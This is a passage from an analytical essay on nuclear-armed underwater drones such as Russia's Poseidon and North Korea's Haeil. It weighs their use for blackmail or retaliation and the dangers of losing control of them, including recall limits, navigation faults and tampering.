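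Alternatively, the drone could attack at a set time unless it received an order to stop, so that doing nothing leads to a strike. A leader who would never order an attack might believably delay the order to stop while waiting for one more concession, or find that it hadn't got through. The target still has a reason to comply, because Moscow can call off the attack if it gets what it wants. This arrangement best supports the case for drones, but it needs a working communication link, which a drone running deep may not have.

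A drone certain to attack would not work as a threat, because the target could not save itself by complying. This limits how far Russia can tie its own hands, since it has to look unable to stop the weapon if the United States intervenes but able to stop it if the United States stays out.

Sensors could in principle make that distinction. Gabriel Honrada, in an Asia Times article that a Russian defense site reposted, mentions a 2022 suggestion in the American naval journal *Proceedings* that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter. That would combine a self-steering vehicle with something close to automated launch. This is speculation, however, and Perimeter was built for retaliation rather than for coercing Washington to stay out of a war over Estonia.

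Washington would also have to believe that the drones had been deployed. Photographers can capture a carrier submarine leaving port, as they did with the Khabarovsk in August 2026, but the submarine launches its drones out of sight. Stealth is supposed to protect the drones, but it also makes them a bad way to send a message. Russia could prove its claim by revealing one drone's position, but it would probably lose that drone.

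The Telegraph article also includes a reply to Alberque's scenario. If Russia threatened the submarine bases, the NATO countries could send their submarines to sea and tell Moscow that they would treat an attack on the bases as a first strike and destroy Russia in response. By this argument, they could fairly easily call Russia's bluff. The counterthreat works well against a drone that waits for an order, because Moscow would have to choose its own destruction, but less well against one that attacks unless told to stop, because a delay or a broken link could then lead to a strike. It also would not save the people living near the bases if a strike occurred. Britain's submarine base at Faslane is only about 40 kilometers from Glasgow.

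So far Russia has only used Poseidon for vaguer threats, which The Insider describes as a regular feature of Russian propaganda. In August 2026, after Britain decided to supply Ukraine with drones that could strike deep inside Russia, the state television host Vladimir Solovyov said that the British should get three days to learn to breathe under water before a Poseidon hit them. The Russian embassy warned that the more London helped Kyiv, the worse the consequences would be for Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham dismissed the warning, according to Hürriyet's *Putin’in kıyamet silahı sahneye çıktı*, a Turkish version of the Telegraph article. These threats barely test Alberque's argument, because no Poseidon was in the water and a television host can't commit Putin to carrying out a threat. Russia couldn't easily have done more, since in July Putin was still describing Poseidon as a project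 that Russia was working to complete and put on combat duty, as Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in October.

### Why weaker states are more exposed

Estonia has no nuclear weapons with which to answer a nuclear threat, so it depends on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. In both the automated case and Alberque's, Russia aims its threat at the governments that are supposed to defend Estonia, so it doesn't have to frighten the Estonians. They might be ready to accept almost any risk to stay independent and still lose, because the decision to defend them would be made in Washington or London by people who care about Estonia less than Estonians do.

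A nuclear drone would make the United States less willing to defend its allies if it brought the danger closer to home. An American president would find it harder to believe that a war in the Baltic would stay there if a Russian Poseidon drone might be lying off the coast of Georgia, where the US Navy has a large submarine base.

Still, alliance promises seem to work in general. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), whose results Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found that countries with a defense pact with a nuclear state were less likely to become targets in violent disputes. Their evidence does not cover nuclear drones, though, and an average can hide the rare crisis in which an adversary tests the promise.

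Ports and coasts are also hard to defend. A harbor can't move, and missile defenses are designed to stop threats from the air. Putin says there is no way to intercept Poseidon, and The Week's *Vladimir Putin’s ‘nuclear tsunami’ missile* reports his boast that it could "put entire states out of operation". Honrada cites a 2021 report from the British think tank Chatham House that describes a speed of up to 70 knots and a diving depth beyond the reach of existing crewed submarines. A small navy would have little hope of catching such a vehicle in the open ocean. Sonar might detect it, as the Greek outlet Newsit notes, but a country would also need something fast enough to stop it.

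The argument from depth is weaker than it looks for the countries most often mentioned as victims. The Baltic is only about 55 meters deep on average, so a drone heading for Tallinn could not hide in deep water, and Russia wouldn't need one there because its missiles can already reach the city. A Haeil off Busan, the port that handles most of South Korea's container trade, would be a serious danger, but North Korean missiles can already reach Busan too. If drones increase the pressure on weaker states, it is probably because they could weaken the resolve of the ally protecting them.

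### When giving in is the better bet

A little arithmetic shows how much a drone would have to change. Go back to the nuclear state that wants its neighbor's island. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the target defies the threat, and *q* the chance if it complies. Let *L* be the loss from a strike and *V* the value of what the target would be giving up. Defiance costs *pL* on average. Compliance costs *V* for certain, plus *qL* for the risk that remains. So the target does better to concede if

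(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *V*

Suppose losing a harbor counts as 200 and losing the island counts as 10. The target should then give in if complying lowers the chance of a strike by more than 5 percentage points. The chances in the table are invented to show how the argument works.

| Threat | Chance of a strike after defiance | Chance of a strike after compliance | Expected loss avoided by complying | Value at stake | Better choice |
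|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missile threat that the target mostly doubts | 2% | 0% | 4 | 10 | Resist |
| A drone in the water that goes home if the target complies | 8% | 0% | 16 | 10 | Concede |
| A drone in the water that may go off anyway | 8% | 4% | 8 | 10 | Resist |

The first two rows show the case for drones. Raising the chance of a strike from 2% to 8% is enough to make complying the better choice, even though a strike is still unlikely, because the loss from a strike is so much larger than the value of the island. But if the neighbor's independence were at stake and it valued that at 100, complying would have to lower the chance of a strike by more than 50 percentage points to be worthwhile. The neighbor should then resist, because the chance is only 8% to begin with.

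If the ally values its promise to the neighbor at 10 and its own harbor at 200, the 8% threat is enough to keep it out of the war, even though the neighbor would have fought on. This is a crude version of de Gaulle's doubt, and it explains why a threat against the ally may succeed when the same threat against the neighbor would fail.

Governments do estimate the chance of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz write that US intelligence agencies at one point saw a chance as high as 50% that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The United States still kept arming Ukraine. One reason may be that a government that gives in once expects to face the same threat again, so more is at stake than the disputed territory. Another is that the lines had not yet collapsed, and US officials could watch how close they came to collapsing.

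The third row is less favorable to blackmail with a drone. The threat after defiance is as believable as before, but the target has less reason to comply if the drone may explode anyway. At 4%, the target expects to lose 18 by complying (8 from the drone and 10 from giving up the island) but only 16 by defying.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might make coercion more effective, since brinkmanship works by increasing the target's sense of risk. Members of the public in their surveys thought automated threats more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. They allow that fear of losing control could also put leaders off automation. But they define an accident as nuclear use when nobody has crossed the red line, which is *q*, the chance of a strike after compliance. An accident that is equally likely whatever the target does raises *p* and *q* by the same amount, so it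 makes the target more afraid without giving it any more reason to concede.

Their suggestion can still be right if giving in shortens the danger. Suppose Moscow never intends to use a drone, but the drone has a 1% chance of exploding by accident each day it stays at sea. If the target defies the threat, the crisis lasts eight days and the total risk is just under 8%. If the target complies at once and the drone is safe within a day, the risk is 1%. Complying then saves about 13 in expected loss, more than the island is worth, so the threat works without any intention behind it, as in the climber example. But if the drone takes four days to recover, complying saves less than 8 and the target should resist. With these numbers, the threat stops working when recovery takes about three days.

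Poseidon could need longer than that just to return from the far end of its range, though Russia might be able to make the warhead safe by signal well before then. The target would have to trust that Moscow had sent the signal and that Poseidon had received it.

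## The case that nuclear drones serve retaliation and add little to blackmail

The case for drones as instruments of coercion assumes that a nuclear threat will win concessions if the target takes it seriously enough. Sechser and Fuhrmann, the leading skeptics of nuclear coercion, think targets seldom take a threat made for gain that seriously, and a new delivery vehicle gives them no reason to change their minds. Russian commentators also see little role for Poseidon in ordinary disputes. They expect it to frighten the West, but they describe it as a way of striking back in a nuclear war.

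### Why skeptics expect the threat to fail

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, argue that, outside self-defense, it is "exceedingly difficult to make coercive nuclear threats believable". They oppose what they call the "nuclear coercionist" school, which holds that an arsenal helps a state win crises and extract concessions as well as defend itself.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest and that using them as punishment would do serious harm to the state that used them. A nuclear state that wanted its neighbor's island could not land troops there with a drone, and a nuclear explosion in the island's harbor would ruin part of what the state wanted. An ordinary invasion fleet could take the island, so a conventional threat may well be more believable. The state could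 punish its neighbor by destroying the main port on the mainland, but it would face severe consequences for doing so.

Using a nuclear weapon would carry a penalty partly because nobody has used one in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, calls this non-use a taboo, meaning that governments expect awful consequences for whoever breaks it. T. V. Paul prefers the weaker word "tradition". The difference matters if a government thinks it has found a special case, because a leader who is only following a tradition is more likely to weigh the consequences of breaking it once than a leader who feels bound by a taboo.

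A drone might lower the penalty for the breach by hiding who was responsible. Satellites can see a ballistic missile launch, but a warhead that explodes under a harbor leaves no trail in the sky. Anonymity would not help a blackmailer, though, because a demand has to come from somebody. Only Russia and North Korea claim to be building such weapons, so the list of suspects would be short anyway.

The skeptics' argument is weaker for an attack on warships far from land. Such an attack could keep an ally's fleet away from the island, and because it would kill sailors but few civilians, the attacker might hope for a milder reaction than to the destruction of a city. But neither Russia nor North Korea has shown that its drone can find a moving ship, and Russia already has other nuclear weapons for use at sea.

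The drone looks redundant against harbors because Russian missiles can reach any coast in the world much sooner. Norman Polmar, whom Honrada's Asia Times article cites, expects Russia to build 30 Poseidons for four submarines, two in the Northern Fleet and two in the Pacific. Those 30 would be less than 1% of Russia's usable warheads. A government that doubts Russia would use any of its other warheads for the sake of an island has little reason to think it would use a Poseidon.

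This argument is a good answer to the view that Poseidon frightens people because of its destructive power, but a weaker one to Alberque's scenario, where the pressure comes from drones already in the water and from what might go wrong with them. The historical record doesn't settle that disagreement. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, notes that Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical study appeared in the same journal issue as a study by Matthew Kroenig, whose work supports the other side. Neither study had any cases involving nuclear drones.

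### A weapon for the worst case

Richard Connolly, a specialist in Russian defense policy at the Royal United Services Institute in London, is skeptical about Poseidon in particular. In the Telegraph article, he compares it to a boutique item that Russia makes in small numbers for the worst possible scenario. If Moscow followed the advice of its television hosts and attacked Britain, he says, Britain would retaliate with Trident, the nuclear missiles on its submarines. He thinks the Russians know this and so won't attack.

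Slovenske novice, a Slovenian newspaper, also reports his view that spending billions on defenses against Poseidon makes little sense. He reasons that Russia would use it only once a general nuclear war was under way, and by then the people it threatened would already be dead.

Connolly is persuasive about a sudden attack on Britain but says less about a government that hopes to gain from a threat without carrying it out. Britain might want to be able to detect the drones even if it could never stop one, because otherwise it could not check a Russian claim that several were lying off Faslane.

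Russian analysts mostly agree with him about the weapon's purpose. Alexei Leonkov, an editor at a Russian military magazine, told News.ru in July 2026 that Poseidon was a "weapon of retribution". He said Russia would fire its intercontinental missiles first, and Poseidon would then make the enemy's coastline uninhabitable. He considered it suitable only for a high-intensity conflict or a third world war. In August Vesti.ru quoted him as saying that Russia would use Poseidons after an exchange of nuclear strikes.

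Another Russian analyst, Yuri Knutov, thinks Russia would not use Poseidon against Ukraine, because it has more proportionate weapons for that war. According to Mail.ru's May 2026 summary of his interview, he said Russia designed Poseidon for use against countries that have nuclear weapons or threaten to use them, chiefly the United States, Britain and France, and would use it only if the state's existence were in danger.

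His example of such a danger is a NATO attempt to seize Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic between Poland and Lithuania. NATO could attempt that with conventional forces, so Knutov's "guaranteed retaliation" includes Russia using nuclear weapons first. That is still a threat made in self-defense, which skeptics find more believable than a threat made for gain. But a state can seize land and then declare it its own, as Russia has done with parts of Ukraine. A nuclear threat to defend that land would protect a conquest, even though it is defensive in form.

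Neither Leonkov nor Knutov speaks for the Russian military. Both were talking to Russian media, where a terrible weapon is easier to praise if it is for defense. Their agreement is better evidence of how Russia wants people to see Poseidon than of Russia's orders for using it in a war.

### The argument from missile defense

The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo is older than missile defense. In the 1950s, Soviet scientists proposed one that would carry a hydrogen bomb to the American coast, according to the Telegraph article. They could not fit a reactor inside, so it could travel only 20 or 30 miles, and military commanders doubted that it would get close enough. Russia returned to the idea in the early 2000s, when its leaders worried that American defenses would make its intercontinental missiles less effective. They wanted to be able to retaliate even if the other side intercepted those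 missiles, according to Net.hr's Croatian article *Isplovila podmornica 'sudnjeg dana', izaziva radioaktivni cunami* (2026).

Putin gives missile defense as his reason for building Poseidon and Burevestnik. According to a Reuters report in Business Day, he has also described them as a response to NATO's eastward enlargement. The second reason fits the retaliation argument poorly, because a country joining NATO doesn't stop Russian missiles from reaching America.

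Present American defenses are far too small to stop a Russian retaliation. Russia deploys more than 1,500 long-range warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed nine in ten, about 150 would remain. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles in mid-flight. Even if every interceptor hit its target, which nobody expects, more than 100 warheads would still arrive.

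Russia's worry makes more sense if it is about future missile defenses. In 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a much larger shield with interceptors in space. A state that takes 15 years to develop a weapon has to start before the shield is finished. But Russia has other ways around a shield. Its Avangard glider can maneuver in flight, and cruise missiles fly too low for space-based interceptors. The Russian commentator Viktor Baranets, whom Lenta.ru quoted in February 2026, claimed that the Burevestnik cruise missile alone can get through any American shield. If he is right, Russia hardly needs Poseidon to get past a shield.

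Poseidon would also be a poor reserve until Russia has more submarines to launch it. A weapon for retaliation has to survive the first attack, and a missile can destroy a submarine at its pier. Britain operates four missile submarines to keep one at sea, because the others may be under repair, in training or between patrols. Russia has one submarine in service that can launch Poseidon. It does not yet have the force that Alexander Stepanov, an analyst at a Russian state academy, described to TASS. He said several Poseidons on duty in the world's oceans could hit practically any adversary, Life.ru reported in July 2026. Even if Russia had four such submarines split between two oceans, either fleet might often have none on patrol.

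Poseidon could still be useful to Russia in negotiations. Reuters interpreted the October 2025 tests partly as a message to Trump to accept Moscow's offers on nuclear arms control. Because Poseidon adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate, Russia would lose little by giving it up, while American officials might make concessions to be rid of it. This gives Russia some leverage, but it is much milder than blackmail over an island.

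### Why a secure second strike may calm a crisis

A state that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to shoot first. Suppose a radar operator reports incoming missiles, and the report may be false. If the leader launches at once, he may start a nuclear war by mistake, but if he waits, he may lose his weapons before he can use them.

Let *w* be the chance that the warning is real, *M* the cost of starting a war by mistake, and *D* the extra loss from having waited if the attack is real. Launching at once is the better choice only if *w* × *D* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *M*, which means

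*w* > *M* / (*M* + *D*)

Suppose *M* is 100. A leader who thinks an attack would destroy nearly all his missiles and leave his country helpless might put *D* at 300. He should launch if he thinks the warning is more than 25% likely to be real. If enough of his weapons would survive for him to retaliate, *D* might be only 5, and he should wait unless he is more than 95% sure. These numbers are invented, and a frightened leader won't do this calculation, but the example shows why survivable weapons make false alarms less dangerous.

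The other side benefits as well, because it has less reason to launch first if it does not fear a panicked launch. Schelling called this problem the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may want peace and still attack because it expects the other to.

For Russia, *D* should already be low because it has missile submarines and missiles it moves by truck. Poseidon could lower *D* further only if Russia's leaders trusted the weapon to work. The drone has never crossed an ocean, so they have little reason to trust it, at least until Russia tests it over a long distance.

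Poseidon would take days to complete a long journey, which seems to rule out a surprise attack and so also supports the retaliation argument. But its owner could send it out early. The drone might cross the ocean fast and noisily, or drift slowly and quietly for a very long time before a final approach, according to *Poseidon*, on the military analysis blog bmanalysis. Alberque calls it a superb first-strike weapon, as well as one for retaliation.

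A stronger reason to doubt that Russia would use Poseidon in a surprise attack is that it couldn't reach most of the weapons Russia would need to destroy. America's land-based missiles sit in silos hundreds of kilometers from any coast, and its submarines on patrol are somewhere in the open ocean. A Poseidon could destroy a submarine base and the boats in it, but the United States could retaliate with the rest of its arsenal. Britain is more exposed because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines based at Faslane. If a hidden drone destroyed the base without warning, Britain would depend on the boat at sea, which would still have enough warheads to devastate Moscow.

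### An American Dead Hand

In "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019), an essay on the website War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an extreme way to make retaliation certain. They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave an American president too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order. They called for an automated response system, using AI, that would carry out decisions people had made in advance.

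Launch would be automated, unlike in Perimeter, where an officer in a bunker probably made the final decision. Lowther and McGiffin wanted this for the same reason that Russian analysts give for Poseidon, to convince an enemy that no first strike could prevent retaliation. But a Poseidon sailing from Russia takes days to arrive, so it does not shorten anyone's time to decide. One already lying off the coast might explode without warning, and neither a president nor an automated system could prevent that.

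Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's center for AI, rejected the proposal within weeks. He strongly supported AI in the armed forces but made an exception for nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz find some evidence that automation makes threats more believable, but they say this does not mean states should automate. They warn that it could raise the risk of nuclear use and lead rivals to arm against each other.

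The calculation about waiting also weakens Lowther and McGiffin's argument. As long as American submarines would survive an attack, *D* is small, so a machine that can reply within minutes gains the country very little. It would still run the full risk of *M* whenever it mistook a false alarm for an attack. Nobody could train it on real examples either, since there has never been a large nuclear attack.

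Lowther and McGiffin fairly reply that surviving submarines are no use if an attack kills everyone who could order them to fire. The United States could instead address that problem by giving commanders standing authority to fire, as it did in the Cold War. Letting more people make the decision has its own dangers, but those people can question whether a warning makes sense.

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, in "The Unavoidable Technology" (2021), also want AI to strengthen nuclear deterrence, but they insist that humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz list them among the scholars who think AI can be stabilizing, for instance by giving leaders earlier and more accurate warning and so more time to think. Better warning would push *w* toward 0 or 1, so a leader would less often have to act on a report that might be wrong. This holds only if the software is as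 reliable as people believe, and an officer who has seen it be right many times may not question its errors.

### A target with no nuclear weapons and no ally

The skeptics' argument is strongest when somebody can retaliate. If the neighbor with the island had no defense treaty, the nuclear state would have little reason to fear for its own cities, and only its leaders' consciences and the political damage from using nuclear weapons would hold it back.

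Some evidence suggests that this is enough. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons and no ally that would use them for it, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. It evidently did not expect a nuclear reply, and none came. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and no defense treaty, has fought Russia since February 2022 without giving in or suffering a nuclear attack. Ukraine is an imperfect test, because nuclear states have given it weapons and support, and in 2022 the United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons there.

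Isolation would also hurt some states less than others. North Korea has lived under heavy sanctions for years, and Russia has already lost much of its trade with the West. But Russia would still have a lot to lose in China and India, which buy most of its oil, and North Korea depends almost entirely on China. If Beijing were willing to overlook the use of a nuclear weapon, much of the skeptics' argument would no longer apply to either state.

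In ordinary brinkmanship, both sides face the danger. But if a nuclear drone lies off the harbor of a country that nobody will defend, an accident would destroy the harbor and leave the drone's owner physically unharmed. The owner can therefore run that risk for longer, and afterwards it might call the explosion an accident and hope for lighter punishment. The threatened country could reasonably find this more frightening than a plain threat to launch a missile, but it would have reason to give way only if doing so made the drone leave sooner.

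However, a nuclear state has the least need of a drone against a country without nuclear weapons or allies, because such a country usually has no defense against a ballistic missile. Russia can threaten its neighbors with short-range missiles, which carry smaller warheads than a drone and would do less damage to whatever it wants to take. Drones can't reach a landlocked country such as Armenia. So even if the skeptics are too optimistic about the fate of a state that stands alone, drones don't necessarily make its position much worse.

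### Whether a survivable arsenal makes its owner bolder

A leader who is certain that nobody will dare attack his country may feel freer to start smaller fights, so a secure second strike may not bring the calm that the retaliation argument assumes. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. The usual example is Kashmir in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, when Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides the territory and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. Some scholars think Pakistan's leaders relied on their new weapons to limit India's response. India did keep its forces on its own side of the line, but it retook most of the heights, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure. The weapons may have made Pakistan bolder, but they didn't help it keep the land it had taken.

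Statistical studies disagree about how common this is. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, a summary of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, reports that nuclear states are no more likely than other states to start military challenges or escalate disputes. Schwartz and Horowitz mention other work that found nuclear-armed states go to war less often, and a 2015 paper by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller that questions such results. Bell and Miller found that pairs of countries in which only one has nuclear weapons have more low-level conflict, though not more wars. They suspect that states take on wider interests once they have the bomb. Their finding is more relevant to a country facing a nuclear neighbor, since pressure over an island would begin at a low level.

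A few dozen Poseidons should make little difference to Russia in either direction. It already had a survivable arsenal when it invaded Ukraine, so a leader who needed the confidence such an arsenal gives had it before the first Poseidon was ready.

North Korea has more to gain. Its arsenal is small, and South Korea openly plans to destroy the North's missiles on the ground if an attack looks imminent, so *D* is high and Kim Jong Un has a strong reason to launch early. A few Haeils already at sea would be out of reach of South Korean missiles and could threaten Busan even if every launcher on land were destroyed. That might make Kim more willing to wait in a crisis, provided the drones worked and he could get them to sea in time. Getting them to sea would be difficult if their charging facilities were among the first targets.

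North Korea's Haeil underwater drone might make Kim Jong Un more willing to provoke a confrontation. But in 2010, when North Korea had at most a handful of nuclear weapons, it shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. It took that risk without a secure second strike, so it is hard to say how much bolder Haeil could make it.

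## The case that losing control of the weapon is the main danger

Some specialists in military technology worry less about blackmail or retaliation than about an owner losing control of a nuclear drone. Arguments about blackmail and retaliation are mostly based on the assumption that the drone will do what its owner wants. But a drone with a live warhead could go astray whether its owner had sent it out to frighten a neighbor or to survive a first strike, and the harm could be much the same.

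Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green make this case most fully in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), arguing that an uncrewed nuclear vehicle could be hacked or slip out of its owner's control, and that either event could start an unintended escalation. SIPRI calls escalation accidental when it follows from a mistake or an unauthorized act, for example if a drone exploded off an American port without anyone in Moscow having ordered an attack. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, has written in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the dangers of giving machines control of nuclear weapons, but his main concern is automated launch, not drones that go astray.

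### Always and never

Armed forces expect a nuclear weapon always to work when the national leader orders its use and never to go off otherwise. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks that meeting both demands is effectively "impossible". A code lock on a missile stops a rogue officer from firing it, but it also stops a loyal officer if everyone who knew the code is dead. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to make sure its weapons would work when needed, and it accepted a greater risk of a launch the leader had not ordered by letting a few officers in a bunker start a nuclear war.

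A submarine's crew makes the compromise easier, because sailors can keep a missile safe for months and still fire it soon after an order arrives. They can also repair a faulty radio, question an order that makes no sense, or disable a weapon that is behaving oddly. A drone can rely only on its software and whatever link it has to its owner.

In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre object mainly to patrols. A government that sends out a nuclear-armed drone to wait gives up physical control of the warhead before deciding to attack, whereas it launches a missile only after deciding. Depp and Scharre think a warhead is safe only if people keep direct physical control of it until the decision to attack. By that standard, Poseidon is much worse than a missile if Russia sends it to wait off a coast, but not much worse if Russia only fires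 it as a slow torpedo. Russia hasn't said which it intends.

Even a slow torpedo is a problem for leaders trying to stop a war. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that a Poseidon traveling at 70 knots would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the edge of the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, Moscow and Washington would be negotiating with a nuclear strike already on its way. Even from near Bermuda, the journey would take more than ten hours.

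### Recalling a drone at depth

Radio waves fade quickly in seawater because salt water conducts electricity. A standard approximation is that a signal loses about 63% of its strength over every *d* meters, where

*d* = 250 / √*f*

and *f* is the frequency in hertz. Navies reach submarines near the surface with signals of around 20,000 hertz, for which *d* is less than 2 meters. Russia reportedly has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at 82 hertz, for which *d* is about 28 meters. At a depth of 100 meters, nearly 3% of that signal's strength is left, which a sensitive receiver can pick up. At 1,000 meters, the depth Russia claims for Poseidon, less than a million-billionth is left.

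A Poseidon at full depth cannot receive radio signals. To receive an order by radio, it would have to rise or trail an antenna far above itself, at times its owner knew about. Sound travels much further than radio under water, but other navies could also hear a signal loud enough to cross an ocean, and a fast drone's own noise might drown it out. Horowitz and colleagues note that underwater links are generally short-range and slow, and that longer ones need relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam.

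Very low frequencies also carry very little information. A similar transmitter that the US Navy used until 2004 needed about 15 minutes to send three letters. That is enough for a prearranged code meaning "stop", but the drone could not easily confirm that it had received the order, so Moscow might not know whether the order had worked. North Korea's Haeil reportedly runs shallow enough that it might receive such a signal, but the country has no known transmitter of this kind, which needs an antenna tens of kilometers long.

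The physical limits on communicating with a submerged drone are certain, but how Poseidon deals with them is a matter of inference. Russia has never said whether it can receive orders after launch. Its designers must still have decided whether it continues or turns back if it receives no signal. Continuing would put the requirement that a nuclear weapon always work when its use is ordered ahead of the requirement that it never be used without authorization, and turning back would do the reverse.

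Suppose Russia launches six Poseidons, one submarine's load, and then tries to call them off. If each drone continues unless recalled and has an independent 10% chance of missing the order (an invented figure), the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Programming the drones to turn back when they lose contact would prevent unwanted strikes, but it would also make any drone that lost contact useless. That would be a bad design for a retaliatory weapon, which is supposed to strike back even if an attack has destroyed Russia's transmitters. Making Poseidon better at retaliation therefore probably makes it harder to recall.

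The same difficulty would be worse for a weapon that waits to be activated. Hruby (2019), in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, mentions reports of a version called Skif that would lie in a container on the seabed until its owner activated it. Jill Hruby, a former director of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote the review for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). She found the reports rare and not fully corroborated. If Skif exists, it would have to receive an order perhaps years after it was last serviced, and not respond to anything else before then.

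### Navigation and target errors

A vehicle that drifts off course by 0.1% of the distance it travels is 10 kilometers off after 10,000 kilometers, and one that drifts by 1% is 100 kilometers off. A stored map of the seabed corrects such errors only where the map is good. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruby and M. Nina Miller, lists planning and controlling a route without GPS among the tasks that are difficult for current technology. Nobody outside Russia and North Korea knows how accurately either country's drone navigates.

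A small error could have serious consequences in narrow waters. Helsinki is about 80 kilometers from Tallinn, and the Japanese island of Tsushima is about 50 kilometers from Busan. A drone that North Korea meant to stop off Busan could end up in Japanese waters, and a government that found it there would have no reason to assume it was there by mistake.

Long journeys can also expose faults that short tests miss. In 2007 a software malfunction hit American F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line on their way to Japan. Horowitz and colleagues report that eight aircraft lost navigation and some of their fuel systems and communications. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their refueling planes. A Poseidon sailing from Kamchatka to California would cross the same line with no pilot and no other craft to follow. Russian engineers may avoid that mistake, but a drone that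 has not yet crossed an ocean could have other faults.

A drone might also reach the right area but attack the wrong target, mainly if it were sent after a moving ship rather than a harbor. Hruby and Miller say machines still struggle to identify objects reliably. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own target, but they warn that if it could, it might hit a third country even though a human had deliberately ordered the launch. A Russian article from 2016 suggested that Poseidon might use AI to avoid antisubmarine forces. H I Sutton disagreed, expecting Poseidon to follow a fairly direct route with simple, and therefore reliable, planning.

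### Interference

Any computer can be tampered with, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, a drone's special weakness is that nobody is aboard to notice and switch off a system that an intruder has taken over. The link that lets the owner recall the drone also gives an intruder a possible way in. A drone without a link is safer from intruders at sea, but its owner can't call it back, and someone could still have tampered with it before it left port.

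Horowitz and colleagues also describe catalytic escalation, in which a third party takes over one state's weapon and uses it against another state to start a war between them. They consider this less likely than other failures. Serim, in *Drone technology and the future of nuclear weapons*, likewise describes autonomous drones as vulnerable to electronic warfare, but gives no example involving a nuclear weapon, and none is publicly known.

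The closest precedent is the loss of an American RQ-170, a secret stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011 after its operators lost contact with it. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Outsiders have never been able to establish which account is correct. If a nuclear drone came ashore in similar circumstances, its owner might not know whether a malfunction or an enemy was responsible.

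### Lost drones and lost warheads

Depp and Scharre also describe a less dramatic case, in which a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles in 2017, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost communications with it. That drone and the RQ-170 were both aircraft, which have better radio contact than underwater drones. They also carried no warheads, and an army would presumably take more care with a nuclear weapon. The two cases show that operators lose drones even in good conditions, but they don't show how often a state would lose a nuclear one.

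Drones at sea are also easy to seize. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American research glider in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby. China returned it five days later. A slow drone like Haeil might be nearly as easy to capture if someone found it.

Countries have lost nuclear weapons too. In February 1958 an American bomber collided with a fighter, and the bomber's crew dropped a hydrogen bomb of more than three tons into shallow water near Tybee Island, Georgia, so that they could land safely. The Air Force searched for about two months and never found it. It says the bomb lacked the capsule needed for a nuclear explosion, although a Pentagon official told Congress in 1966 that it was a complete weapon. In January 1966 another American bomber broke up over Palomares, Spain, with four hydrogen bombs aboard, and one of them fell into the Mediterranean.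 The Navy needed about 80 days to recover it, even though a fisherman had watched it come down.

The closest precedent for a Poseidon on the seabed is the Soviet submarine Komsomolets, which caught fire and sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989. It still lies about 1,700 meters down with its reactor and two nuclear torpedoes. Norwegian researchers who visited the wreck in 2019 found radioactive cesium leaking from it, though the sea diluted it quickly.

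None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. At Palomares the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland, but the warheads' design prevented a nuclear explosion. A drone that ran aground or sank would probably also result in a lost warhead and a contaminated site rather than a destroyed city. But nobody outside Russia knows how Poseidon's warhead is protected or when in the journey it becomes ready to explode. If it is ready from launch, the comparison with Palomares is much less reassuring.

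### The Nyonoksa explosion

The most serious accident so far in Russia's work on these weapons, which probably didn't involve a warhead, was an explosion and fire on August 8, 2019, on a platform in the White Sea off the Nyonoksa missile test site. Hruby reports that five scientists from Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory died, that two or more other people may also have died, and that others were injured. In the nearby town of Severodvinsk, radiation rose to between four and 16 times its usual level for about two hours. Assuming a normal background of about 0.1 microsieverts an hour, the highest dose in the town would have been a little over 3 microsieverts, less than a passenger receives on a transatlantic flight.

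Russian officials first described a test of a liquid-fueled rocket engine and later added that it had an "isotope power source". Putin acknowledged only that the work concerned a promising weapon. Hruby lists several explanations circulating by September 2019. American newspapers mostly suspected a test of the Burevestnik cruise missile, while other reports suggested a reactor for Poseidon. A third theory, that the radiation came from a device for keeping another missile warm, became unlikely once hospital staff and weather stations identified the radioactive isotopes. Some reports said a crew had been recovering a Burevestnik from an earlier test.

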